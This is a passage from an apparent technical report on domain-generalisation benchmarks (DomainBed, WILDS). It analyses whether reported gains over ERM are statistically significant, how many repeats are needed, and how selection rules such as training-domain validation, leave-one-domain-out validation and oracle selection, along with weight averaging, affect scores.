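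When only the objective changed, none of the twelve alternatives significantly beat ERM in either set of tests, and several did significantly worse on new datasets. ERM++, a set of improvements to ordinary training, did best on new datasets, but its 0.8-point gain was not significant. RSC again failed to beat ERM, scoring 3.8 points lower on new datasets and 0.3 lower on new positions when averaged over all the settings in its search. Those averages include poor settings that validation would have rejected, so they measure how sensitive RSC is to tuning rather than its best performance.

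DDG, an architectural module that adjusts the network's filters to each input, did better. It raised accuracy on new datasets by a significant 1.4 points on average, but the gain depended heavily on the network. On new datasets, DDG raised a transformer's accuracy by 5.7 points but lowered a ResNet's by 1.2. The transformer also gained 6.5 points on new positions. It had the lowest ERM score of the four networks in both sets of tests, so it had the most room to improve.

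Combinations gained more than single changes. ERM++ with DDG scored 70.5% on new datasets, 2.9 points above ERM, and ERM++ with DDG and pretraining scored 52.5% on new positions, a gain of 4.9 points. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by accuracy on the test domains, so the winning margins are probably too large. The ranking is better evidence for DDG than for any single combination, because the ten best combinations on new datasets all used it, with five different objectives.

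## How much of a difference three repeats can show

Three repeats are enough to detect a one-point gain on DomainNet but far too few on Terra Incognita, where the same method's score can change by several points from one repeat to the next. Whether a reported gain could be due to chance also depends on how many comparisons the researchers made and what they varied between repeats.

### What varies between repeats

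Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz redo the whole random search in each repeat so that the error bars reflect luck in the search. In the earlier IRM example, twenty draws found a good setting 68% of the time, so a researcher who searched only once would report a good score about two times in three and a poor one otherwise.

The initial weights and the data split also vary. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of variation changed the results on five ordinary tasks, such as classifying small photographs and predicting which peptides bind to an immune-system protein. They changed each source in turn 200 times while keeping the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and new initial weights generally caused less than half as much. They also ran 20 independent searches with each of three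 tuning methods. On average, randomness in the search caused as much variance as the initial weights, although each search could try 200 settings. DomainBed's searches try only 20, so this randomness may matter more there. However, none of the five tasks involved a change of domain.

Repeats that reuse one tuned setting are not independent, because they share the luck of that search. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the scores have an average correlation $\rho$, the mean of $k$ repeats has variance

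$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Only the first term shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. With $\rho = 0.5$, a hundred repeats leave a variance of about $0.5\sigma^2$, the same as two independent searches would. Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same in practice. Even on the most favourable task, up to 100 runs that changed only the initial weights were no more precise than two complete repeats of search and training. When the runs also varied the data split and the other randomness in training, 100 of them were as precise as 2 to 100 complete repeats, depending on the task, and took 1/51 of the computing time. DomainBed's three full repeats can therefore give a more precise estimate than a hundred runs that vary only the initial weights.

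### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how much individual repeats vary around their mean. The standard error measures how uncertain that mean is, and for $n$ independent repeats it equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Extra repeats shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

DomainBed reports standard errors after a ± sign and WILDS reports standard deviations in brackets, so with three runs the same spread looks 1.7 times larger in a WILDS table. For example, ERM's 46.1 ± 1.8 on Terra Incognita has a standard deviation of 3.1, while its 31.0 (1.3) on iWildCam has a standard deviation of 1.3, although the two results look about equally noisy as printed. DomainBed's error bars are also nearly a fifth too small, and the usual formula raises the 3.1 to 3.8.

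### Three tests

A t-test divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference, $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, to give $t$. The p-value, calculated from $t$, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods performed equally well. With three repeats per method, the test has four degrees of freedom, and $t$ must exceed 2.78 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Unless credited to a paper, the tests and estimates from here on were calculated for this report from published means and error bars.

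| Dataset | Method | ERM | Gain | Standard error of the gain | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | CORAL, 68.7 ± 0.3 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 5.2 | 0.007 |
| Terra Incognita | SagNet, 48.6 ± 1.0 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| iWildCam | CORAL, 32.8 (0.1) | 31.0 (1.3) | 1.8 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

The largest gain, SagNet's on Terra Incognita, has the weakest evidence. ERM's scores there are very noisy, with a standard error of 4.4 points at one of the four camera locations. CORAL's gain on Office-Home looks well supported, although using the usual standard error formula lowers $t$ to 4.2 and raises the p-value to 0.013.

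The iWildCam result is weaker than it looks, because the test assumes that both methods are equally noisy and ERM's standard deviation is thirteen times CORAL's. A version of the test without that assumption has only two degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of 0.14. Each method's three runs also use the same tuned setting, so the test covers only those two settings.

All these tests assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which three values are too few to check. A rank test avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores. But with three repeats per method, the p-value of a two-sided rank test can never be as low as 0.05. Even if all three CORAL scores were higher than all three ERM scores, it would be 0.10, because 2 of the 20 possible orderings are that extreme.

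### Ninety-one comparisons

DomainBed compares thirteen methods with ERM on seven datasets, which makes 91 comparisons. If every method were equal to ERM, four or five comparisons would still have p-values below 0.05 on average, and about half of those would be improvements over ERM. With the usual formula for the standard error, about seven of the 91 are improvements with p-values below 0.05. Three are on Office-Home (CORAL, SagNet and Mixup), three on Colored MNIST (ARM, Group DRO and IRM) and one on DomainNet (CORAL). The comparisons are not independent, because all thirteen methods are compared with the same ERM score on each dataset. If ERM had three unlucky searches on Office-Home, every other method would look better there.

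The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00055, so $t$ must exceed about 10. CORAL would have needed a lead of more than five points on Office-Home to pass. Only ARM's lead on Colored MNIST (56.2 ± 0.2 against 51.5 ± 0.1) clearly passes. But when the test domain had reversed colours, ARM scored 10.2%, about the same as ERM. Its whole gain came from the other two test domains, so ARM did not solve the problem that the dataset illustrates, even though its gain was highly significant.

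The correction is strict because it guards against even one false positive among the 91 comparisons, so a result that fails it may still be real. CORAL beat ERM on all four Office-Home domains. It also led by 2.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation and by 2.0 with oracle selection. These selection rules choose partly among the same networks, so their results are not independent confirmation, but CORAL probably has a small advantage on this dataset.

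Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was significant in a t-test at the 0.05 level. ARM's result shows that this cannot be true of every dataset separately. They probably meant the average over all seven datasets, which they discuss in the preceding sentence. CORAL leads ERM by 0.9 points on that average. If the datasets are independent, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4, a $t$ of 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.08, which fits their statement. Terra Incognita alone contributes more than 80% of the variance in this comparison, so its noise largely determines whether the average gain counts as significant.

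Counting the datasets on which a method wins avoids this problem but needs many datasets. CORAL tied with ERM on the two datasets based on MNIST and beat it on the other five. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard way to compare two methods across datasets, cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five datasets. If each comparison with ERM were a coin toss, the chance that at least one of thirteen methods won all five would be about 34%. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets, too few for such tests to have much power.

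*Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) compares three methods for outlining organs in medical scans over 14 domain-generalisation experiments. The software package Autorank chooses a suitable test, limits the overall chance of a false positive to 5%, and calculates how far apart two methods must be to count as different. Fourteen results give such a test much more power than five, but the experiments combine fewer than 14 datasets, so they are probably less independent than the test assumes.

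Rankings can be stable across repeats even when the differences between adjacent methods are not. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the three best methods for recognising actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures from video and sound scored 70.95, 70.81 and 70.17, with standard deviations of about 1. The order of the first two is uncertain, but the same two methods came top with each of the three seeds, and the same method always came last. If all nine methods were equally good, the chance of the same two coming top every time would be about 1 in 1,300. However, each method used the same tuned settings for all three seeds, so some of this stability could come from a lucky search for those settings.

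*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* proposes a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences rather than noise. We can estimate it roughly for the fourteen methods on Terra Incognita. Their average scores have a variance of 3.2, and noise of the size given by the error bars would produce about 1.8 on its own. Repeats of a single method would therefore show more than half of the variance seen between methods on this dataset, so its ranking is a poor guide to which method is best.

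### The test domain

DomainBed's error bars leave out variation between test domains, because each repeat's score is already an average over them. For example, ERM's 85.5 ± 0.2 on PACS averages scores that range from 79.3% on sketches to 97.2% on photographs.

*DGSAM* (2025), which introduces a training method, reports two standard deviations for each result on DomainBed, one across repeats and one across test domains. The second measures how evenly a method performs across domains, which is useful to someone who cannot choose the new domain. It is not an error bar for comparing methods, because every method scores higher on photographs than on sketches.

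CORAL's gains over ERM on the four Office-Home domains were 4.0, 2.0, 0.7 and 1.8 points. A paired t-test on these gains gives $t = 3.1$ with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.05. Whereas the earlier test on Office-Home checked whether CORAL would beat ERM again on the same four domains, this one checks, roughly, whether it would do so on a fifth, and four domains are barely enough to tell.

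Comparing methods in bad cases requires even more domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a method meant to do well on most domains, not only on average. It reports average scores on DomainBed because four or six domains are too few to compare methods on their worst domains, but it warns that comparing averages alone can mislead.

### Averages that hide a failed run

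One of MMD's three repeats on DomainNet, where it scored 23.4 ± 9.5, almost certainly failed. Scores of about 35%, 35% and 0% would produce this mean and error bar. One high score and two low ones would also fit, but the high one would have to be about 47%, and no method averaged more than 41.5% on this dataset. Without the failed repeat, MMD would still be about six points behind ERM on DomainNet, but its average over all seven datasets would rise from 63.3% to about 65.0%, and Group DRO would be last instead.

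Oracle selection gave almost the same result for MMD (23.5 ± 9.4), so the selection rule did not cause the failure. Apparently, none of the search's runs in that repeat ended with a usable network. If only one setting in twenty works for MMD on DomainNet, a search of twenty settings has a 36% chance of finding none that work, so the failure could be bad luck. It could also be a technical fault, and the published numbers fit both explanations.

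A failed run can also look like a gain. With leave-one-domain-out validation, IRM averaged 40.3% on Colored MNIST and ERM 36.7%. IRM's lead comes from the test domain with reversed colours, where it scored 23.1 ± 10.7 and ERM 10.0 ± 0.0. These scores fit two IRM repeats near 10% and one near 49%. With only two labels, 49% is about chance, so the third network was probably guessing. Guessing scores higher than relying on misleading colours, but it does not mean that IRM learned the digits' shapes.

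On Camelyon17, ERM itself is unstable. Ten runs with the same hyperparameters and the same test hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the scores are roughly normal, two single runs of ERM will differ by five points or more about 58% of the time. A researcher who ran a baseline and a new method once each could easily report a five-point gain for a method that had no effect.

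Ten runs lower the standard error of ERM's mean to 2.0 points. That is enough to show that CORAL, at 59.5%, really did worse than ERM ($t = 3.4$), but not to distinguish ERM from Group DRO, at 68.4%.

### How many repeats a one-point gain needs

Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the smallest difference that $k$ repeats of each method can distinguish from noise:

$$z\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{k}}.$$

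Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of single repeats, and $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. A true gain of this size would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with about 2.8, so detecting a one-point gain takes roughly $7.8\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)$ repeats of each method, plus one or two because the standard deviations are estimates. The table applies this calculation to CORAL and ERM, using the usual formula for DomainBed's standard deviations.

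| Dataset | Standard deviation, ERM | Standard deviation, CORAL | Repeats of each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| PACS | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Office-Home | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 |
| iWildCam | 1.3 | 0.1 | 15 |
| VLCS | 0.8 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Terra Incognita | 3.8 | 2.1 | 150 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 790 |

These numbers are rough. A standard deviation estimated from three repeats has a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to six times it, so ERM's small error bar on PACS (± 0.2), for example, may be due to luck. The numbers also assume a single comparison planned in advance. Correcting for thirteen methods would raise them by about three quarters. For the average over DomainBed's seven datasets, five or six repeats would be enough to detect a one-point gain in a single comparison.

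Under DomainBed's protocol, 150 repeats on Terra Incognita would require 12,000 networks per method instead of 240. When two procedures can share the same trained networks, pairing their results on each network reduces noise and takes less compute. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares rules for choosing a checkpoint on the same 540 DomainBed runs, which cancels much of the variation between runs. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the paired differences 10,000 times. But the 540 runs come from only three hyperparameter seeds and three trial seeds, combined with five methods and twelve test domains. By the paper's own account, the intervals ignore the dependence between runs that share a seed, so they are probably too narrow.

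A statistically significant gain may still be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how often method A would beat method B if both were run again. They call A better if the result is significant and the estimate is compatible with A winning at least 75% of the time. In simulations with 50 repeats, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements. A rule that required the average gain to exceed a fixed threshold missed about 90%. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and produced a false winner about 10% of the time.

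If scores are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table, a method truly one point better than ERM would win about 87% of single repeats on Office-Home and about 59% on Terra Incognita. The Terra Incognita rate is below their threshold no matter how many repeats confirm the gain.

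## Experiments on choosing a model without seeing the test domain

In DomainBed, the selection rule affects scores more than the choice of method does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the same ERM networks using three rules and got an average accuracy of 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7% with the oracle. When every method used training-domain validation, none beat ERM by more than 0.9 points.

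### ERM's score under three rules

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

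Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task most closely, but it gave all fourteen methods their lowest average accuracy, between 2.1 points (Group DRO) and 5.0 points (VREx) below training-domain validation. Colored MNIST accounts for more than 60% of ERM's gap. On PACS, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation for every method, by 2.5 points on average, though ERM's gap there shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8 in the larger search of 100 settings.

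The paper's text gives the oracle's advantage for ERM as 2.3 points, but its results table gives 2.1. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this advantage as a sign that better selection rules are possible. If so, most of the room for improvement is on Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, which account for 90% of the advantage. On the other five datasets, the oracle adds only 0.3 points on average. On Terra Incognita, it raised ERM's accuracy by 3 to 10 points at all four camera locations, even though it could use only final checkpoints. The searches had therefore produced much better networks than the ones training-domain validation chose.

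The order of the methods changes less than their scores. CORAL has the highest average under all three rules, and ERM ranks fifth, seventh and joint third. Comparing scores obtained under different rules can mislead. A researcher who tuned a new method with the oracle but copied ERM's score from the training-domain table would give the new method an advantage of about two points.

### Why IRM wins on Colored MNIST only with the oracle

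IRM has a large lead over ERM on only one DomainBed dataset, Colored MNIST, where it scores 67.7% to ERM's 57.8% with oracle selection. *Fishr* (2021), which introduces a related training method, describes how the dataset is made. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, and the labels of a random 25% of the images are swapped. Each digit is then coloured to agree with its label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain.

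Because of the swapped labels, a model that uses only shape has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues used ERM to train a model on grey versions of the images, which have no colour cue, and it reached 73.0% in the domain with reversed colours.

Suppose that domain is the test domain, so that colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data and shape 75%. When the two cues disagree about an image, the odds that colour is right are

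$$\frac{0.85}{0.15} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 1.9.$$

The best guess therefore always follows from the colour, whatever the shape, so training-domain validation selects the colour model.

The other two test domains do not pose this problem. When the 90% domain is the test domain, the network trains on the 80% and 10% domains, and colour agrees with the label 45% of the time overall. Colour is then almost useless for predicting the label, so ERM learns the shapes.

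| Method and rule | Test domain 90% | Test domain 80% | Test domain 10% (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| IRM, leave-one-domain-out | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| ERM, oracle | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
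| IRM, oracle | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

The 50% scores under leave-one-domain-out validation look like guessing, probably because of how the rule works. When the 90% domain is the test domain, each extra network trains on one of the remaining domains and is scored on the other, where colour works the opposite way. A network that uses colour scores 10% or 20% there, while one that has learned nothing scores about 50%. The rule therefore favours settings at which training fails. This accounts for about two of the 3.4 points by which the rule trails for ERM, so the average exaggerates how badly it does on ordinary photographs and drawings.

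IRM's ten-point gain with oracle selection comes entirely from the reversed domain, where it scored 58.5% and ERM 28.7%. Much of that gain does not require learning the digit shapes, because random guessing in that domain would score 50% and raise ERM's three-domain average by 7.1 points. IRM's standard error is 3.3 points, or 4.0 with the usual formula, so its score over three repeats is not clearly above chance. MMD scored 50.6 ± 0.2 in the same domain and beat ERM's average by 5.5 points, probably because oracle selection favoured networks that were guessing.

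Still, the IRM search contained networks that relied on colour less than any the oracle found in the ERM search, so the penalty does have an effect. Those networks are hard to find without test labels. The original demonstration of IRM had the same problem. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's hyperparameters by performance on the test set and ERM's arbitrarily. *Fishr* lists the winning values from a random search of 50 trials, including a penalty weight of about 91,000. In DomainBed's search, only one draw in six has a weight above 10,000.

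*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also reports new runs on Colored MNIST. IRM easily beat ERM in test loss, but selecting a model using the training domains would have produced an IRM network notably worse than a predictor that ignores its input. On a second version of the problem, which illustrates a failure of the IRM penalty, the two methods had about the same test loss.

*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* proves that no rule using only training domains can choose the better checkpoint for every possible test domain. If two checkpoints give different answers for some input, one possible test domain contains only that input, labelled with the first checkpoint's answer, and another contains only that input, labelled with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so the rule must choose the same checkpoint in both and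 will be wrong in one. This formalises the earlier point that every selection rule assumes something about the test domain.

### Why DomainBed and WILDS disagree

DomainBed's results favour validation on the training domains, whereas WILDS uses a validation set from other domains. Koh and colleagues checked the WILDS choice by tuning ERM with each kind of validation set on the six datasets that allow the comparison. The table shows OOD test scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

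| Dataset | Tuned on ID validation data | Tuned on OOD validation data |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

The three differences all favour the OOD validation set, but none is statistically significant. The largest, on Camelyon17, has a p-value of about 0.1. OOD validation did no harm on these datasets, but the evidence that it helped is weak. Koh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement with DomainBed could come from the number of domains, how different they are, or the exact procedures.

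DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule chooses hyperparameters using networks trained on one domain fewer than the final network. On PACS, that means two styles instead of three, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three. In WILDS, ID and OOD tuning choose among the same networks, none of which trained on the validation domains. Both rules therefore lose whatever accuracy the extra training data would have added, and comparing them cannot show how much that is. If networks tuned on ID data also trained on the iWildCam validation cameras, ID tuning might come out ahead.

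The number of validation domains probably matters too. The iWildCam validation set covers 32 cameras, while leave-one-domain-out validation on Terra Incognita averages over three. But Camelyon17 has a single validation hospital and showed the largest gain from OOD validation, so the number of domains alone cannot explain the disagreement. The validation shift may also need to resemble the test shift. One new hospital is a reasonable stand-in for another, but a network's accuracy on cartoons is a poor guide to its accuracy on photographs.

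Veet Zaveri's experiments in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* bear on both explanations. For each test domain of VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri trained networks with the same 64 settings and measured all of them on the test domain, which shows how much accuracy each selection rule lost. The network chosen by training-domain validation was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64, and the one chosen by average accuracy on held-out domains was 2.1 points below, which agrees with DomainBed. A rule can separate good settings from bad ones and still choose poorly among the best few, and the rankings of all 64 settings gave a more mixed result. On Office-Home, the held-out domains ranked the settings slightly better than training-domain validation did (a rank correlation with test accuracy of 0.98 against 0.94), but on VLCS they ranked them worse (0.67 against 0.81).

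Zaveri also tested a mixed rule, described below, on Terra Incognita and on SVIRO, a set of synthetic pictures of car interiors with ten domains. Leaving out a domain should do little harm on SVIRO, where it reduces the training domains from nine to eight. If losing a training domain were the main problem, a rule based on held-out domains should have done better on SVIRO than on Terra Incognita, but the mixed rule lost 0.3 points on SVIRO and gained 0.4 on Terra Incognita. Both differences are small relative to the noise, and Zaveri does not claim to have separated the effect of losing a domain from the value of validating on one.

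### How well validation scores predict test scores

On Camelyon17, ten ERM runs tuned on ID data averaged 98.7% accuracy on held-out image patches from the same slides as the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the test hospital, the standard deviation was 4.9 points. ID validation accuracy therefore gave almost no information about which runs would do better there.

Conversely, an OOD validation set can show differences that vanish on the test set. For *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Kazuki Irie and colleagues re-ran the ERM baseline on iWildCam and saved two checkpoints from each run, one with the best accuracy on the validation cameras and one with the best macro F1. The first was more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%). Irie and colleagues point out that the validation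 and test cameras are also out of distribution with respect to each other, so an improvement on one set need not carry over to the other.

The small variety of animals at each camera may make this worse. Irie and colleagues found fewer than five of the 182 classes at half of the cameras, and no more than 24 at any camera. The species in a validation set of 32 cameras can therefore depend quite a lot on which cameras are chosen.

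Their main recommendation is to choose a separate checkpoint for each metric, which the official WILDS procedure does not do. On iWildCam, the choice of metric changed macro F1 on the validation cameras by 1.7 points (38.3 against 36.6), about as much as CORAL's lead over ERM on the test cameras. Two papers could therefore report different macro F1 scores only because they chose checkpoints differently. However, this comparison overstates the benefit, because a checkpoint chosen for its validation F1 will always have the better validation F1.

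In their FMoW results, choosing checkpoints by accuracy in the worst region rather than by total accuracy raised worst-region accuracy in four training configurations by 1.1 to 2.9 points on the validation set, but by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on the test set. The validation set ranked the four configurations in the same order as the test set, so in this small sample it was more useful for choosing settings than for choosing checkpoints.

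### Averaging the weights of a network

Validation accuracy can also fail to predict test accuracy because test accuracy fluctuates during training. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, recorded both accuracies at regular intervals in ERM runs on five DomainBed datasets. On Terra Incognita, validation accuracy changed smoothly while accuracy at the unseen camera rose and fell by large amounts. They compared the two accuracies using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the checkpoints in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

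Their remedy is to keep a running average of the network's weights alongside the network itself. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and averaging begins at step $t_0$, the averaged weights are

$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{t'=t_0}^{t}\theta_{t'}.$$

Arpit and colleagues continue training the ordinary weights and use the averaged network for validation and final prediction. They started averaging at step 100 in all their benchmark runs, so the method adds no hyperparameter to tune. SWAD, an earlier weight-averaging method, uses validation loss to decide when to start and stop averaging, and has three hyperparameters.

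The correlations below are averages over each dataset's test domains, and the accuracies come from the same paper's benchmark.

| Dataset | Rank correlation, ordinary weights | Rank correlation, averaged weights | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, averaged weights | Accuracy, ensemble of six averaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
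| Office-Home | 0.35 | 0.80 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 47.4 |

Averaging raised the correlation between validation and test accuracy for 19 of the 22 test domains. The exceptions were two of the VLCS photo collections and the photographs in PACS, where the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38. A network pretrained on photographs already recognises them well, so training it on art and sketches probably lowers its accuracy on photographs while its validation accuracy rises.

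A high correlation within a run can arise just because averaging makes validation and test accuracy both rise steadily. Their ranks then agree almost perfectly, and the selection rule picks a late checkpoint. This seems to have happened on DomainNet, where the correlation is exactly 1 for all six test domains. The practical benefit is that the choice of checkpoint then matters little.

The gain in accuracy does not follow the gain in correlation either. Accuracy rose 3.1 points on PACS, where correlation hardly changed, and 2.0 points on Terra Incognita, where correlation changed most. Averaging therefore seems to help mainly by producing a better network. It also helps when the domain does not change. When Arpit and colleagues pooled all four Office-Home domains and tested on held-out images from the same mixture, averaging raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, a gain of 6.5 points, compared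 with 4.0 points on unseen domains.

Their explanation is that an averaged network approximates an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many networks. To see this, expand the output of each network $\theta_t$ around the averaged weights $\hat\theta$:

$$f(\theta_t) \approx f(\hat\theta) + (\theta_t - \hat\theta)^\top \nabla f(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_t - \hat\theta)^\top \nabla^2 f(\hat\theta)\,(\theta_t - \hat\theta).$$

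The middle term averages to zero over all steps because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Arpit and colleagues computed the last term for 1,000 test images from one Terra Incognita location and found it close to zero. The averaged network's output is therefore about the same as the average output of the networks along the run. An ensemble has a lower expected loss on a new domain than its individual members because it removes the part of the loss caused by disagreement among them.

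Weight averaging does not solve the harder problem of choosing hyperparameters. When Arpit and colleagues compared separate runs on PACS and Terra Incognita, validation accuracy was a poor guide to how the runs ranked on the test domain, with or without averaging. Their ensemble of averages avoids that choice by combining the weight-averaged networks from all six runs for a test domain. Its mean accuracy on the five datasets was 68.0%, against 66.8% for an ensemble of six ordinary networks, 66.5% for single weight-averaged networks and 64.0% for single ordinary ones. However, it requires running six networks for every prediction.

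Arpit and colleagues got the 64.0% by averaging the test scores of all six of their runs, without choosing a best one. They fixed the learning rate and batch size at DomainBed's defaults and varied only dropout and weight decay. They trained for longer on DomainNet, but on the other four datasets their ERM averaged 69.1%, compared with 68.9% for DomainBed's ERM, which used the best of twenty settings by training-domain validation. For ERM on these four datasets, searching a wide range of settings and selecting by validation accuracy did no better than using sensible defaults.

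### Rules proposed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept to training-domain validation for most comparisons. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from body sensors, uses it as the main rule, adds oracle results, and notes that most studies in that area also use training-domain validation. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) plots the test accuracy of every hyperparameter setting and shows that selection on a held-out training domain missed many better models, including some with test accuracy above 90%. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

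Some new rules select a model by how reliable its probabilities are as well as by its accuracy. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Jinshi Liu and colleagues keep the checkpoints whose validation accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best in the run. They then choose among these using two measures computed on the training domains. Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes, and calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right.

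Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS and tested it on 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Test accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. The probabilities on the test domains improved slightly but more reliably. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the rule lowered test accuracy in 118, and in 76 of those the drop was at least one point.

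Without the accuracy filter, choosing by calibration error picked the untrained network at step 0, which had an accuracy of 2% to 3%, in about 95% of the Office-Home runs. An untrained network can be well calibrated if it gives low confidence to every answer. Similarly, a network that guesses can be chosen under leave-one-domain-out validation on Colored MNIST.

On Colored MNIST, the filter can exclude the better-calibrated model. When the reversed domain is the test domain, a model that uses colour is right 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. If its confidence is 85%, it is five points off in each. A model that uses shape and has 75% confidence is right 75% of the time in both, so a calibration rule would prefer it. But the shape model is ten points less accurate on validation data, so a filter with a tolerance of 0.5 points would exclude it before the comparison.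 A filter loose enough to admit it would also admit many poor networks on ordinary datasets.

Zaveri instead looked for rules that favour consistent accuracy across held-out training domains. The first rule gave equal weight to the average accuracy and the lowest. With the same search algorithm, its test accuracy was 0.1 points lower than that of training-domain validation on PACS and 0.3 points lower on a set of product reviews. Only the drop on the reviews was statistically significant. The rule also required training three networks for each candidate setting instead of one.

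For the second attempt, Zaveri used the results on VLCS and Office-Home to design a two-step rule. It keeps the 16 of 64 settings with the best training-domain validation scores, then chooses the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out domains minus the standard deviation across them. On Colored MNIST, both of Zaveri's formulas would still choose the colour model over the shape model. The colour model's 90% and 80% give it a score of 82.5 under the first formula and 80 under the second, while the shape model scores 75 under both.

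Zaveri fixed the second rule before running anything on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, so test results from those datasets could not influence its design. Few studies of selection rules take this precaution. With the two datasets weighted equally, the rule's average gain over training-domain validation was 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0). As intended, all 14 of its choices had better consistency scores on the training domains than the settings they replaced, but the rule did better on only five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine.

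The random seed of the final training run also affected the comparison, changing which of the two chosen settings scored higher in 11 of the 14 test domains. Zaveri then compared nine variants of the rule on all four datasets, and none met the study's criteria for another test on new data. One criterion was an average gain of at least 0.1 points, much less than the gains most papers on new training methods report.

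## What better-tuned baselines do to reported gains

Several research groups have kept ERM's objective and improved the network, the pretrained weights or the training procedure. The gains from these changes are mostly larger than those reported for new methods on the same datasets. New methods usually still help when added to these stronger baselines, but by much less than their original papers reported.

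### Network size and augmentation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM with two sizes of network, each with and without their augmentation, and chose models by training-domain validation.

| Network | Augmentation | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
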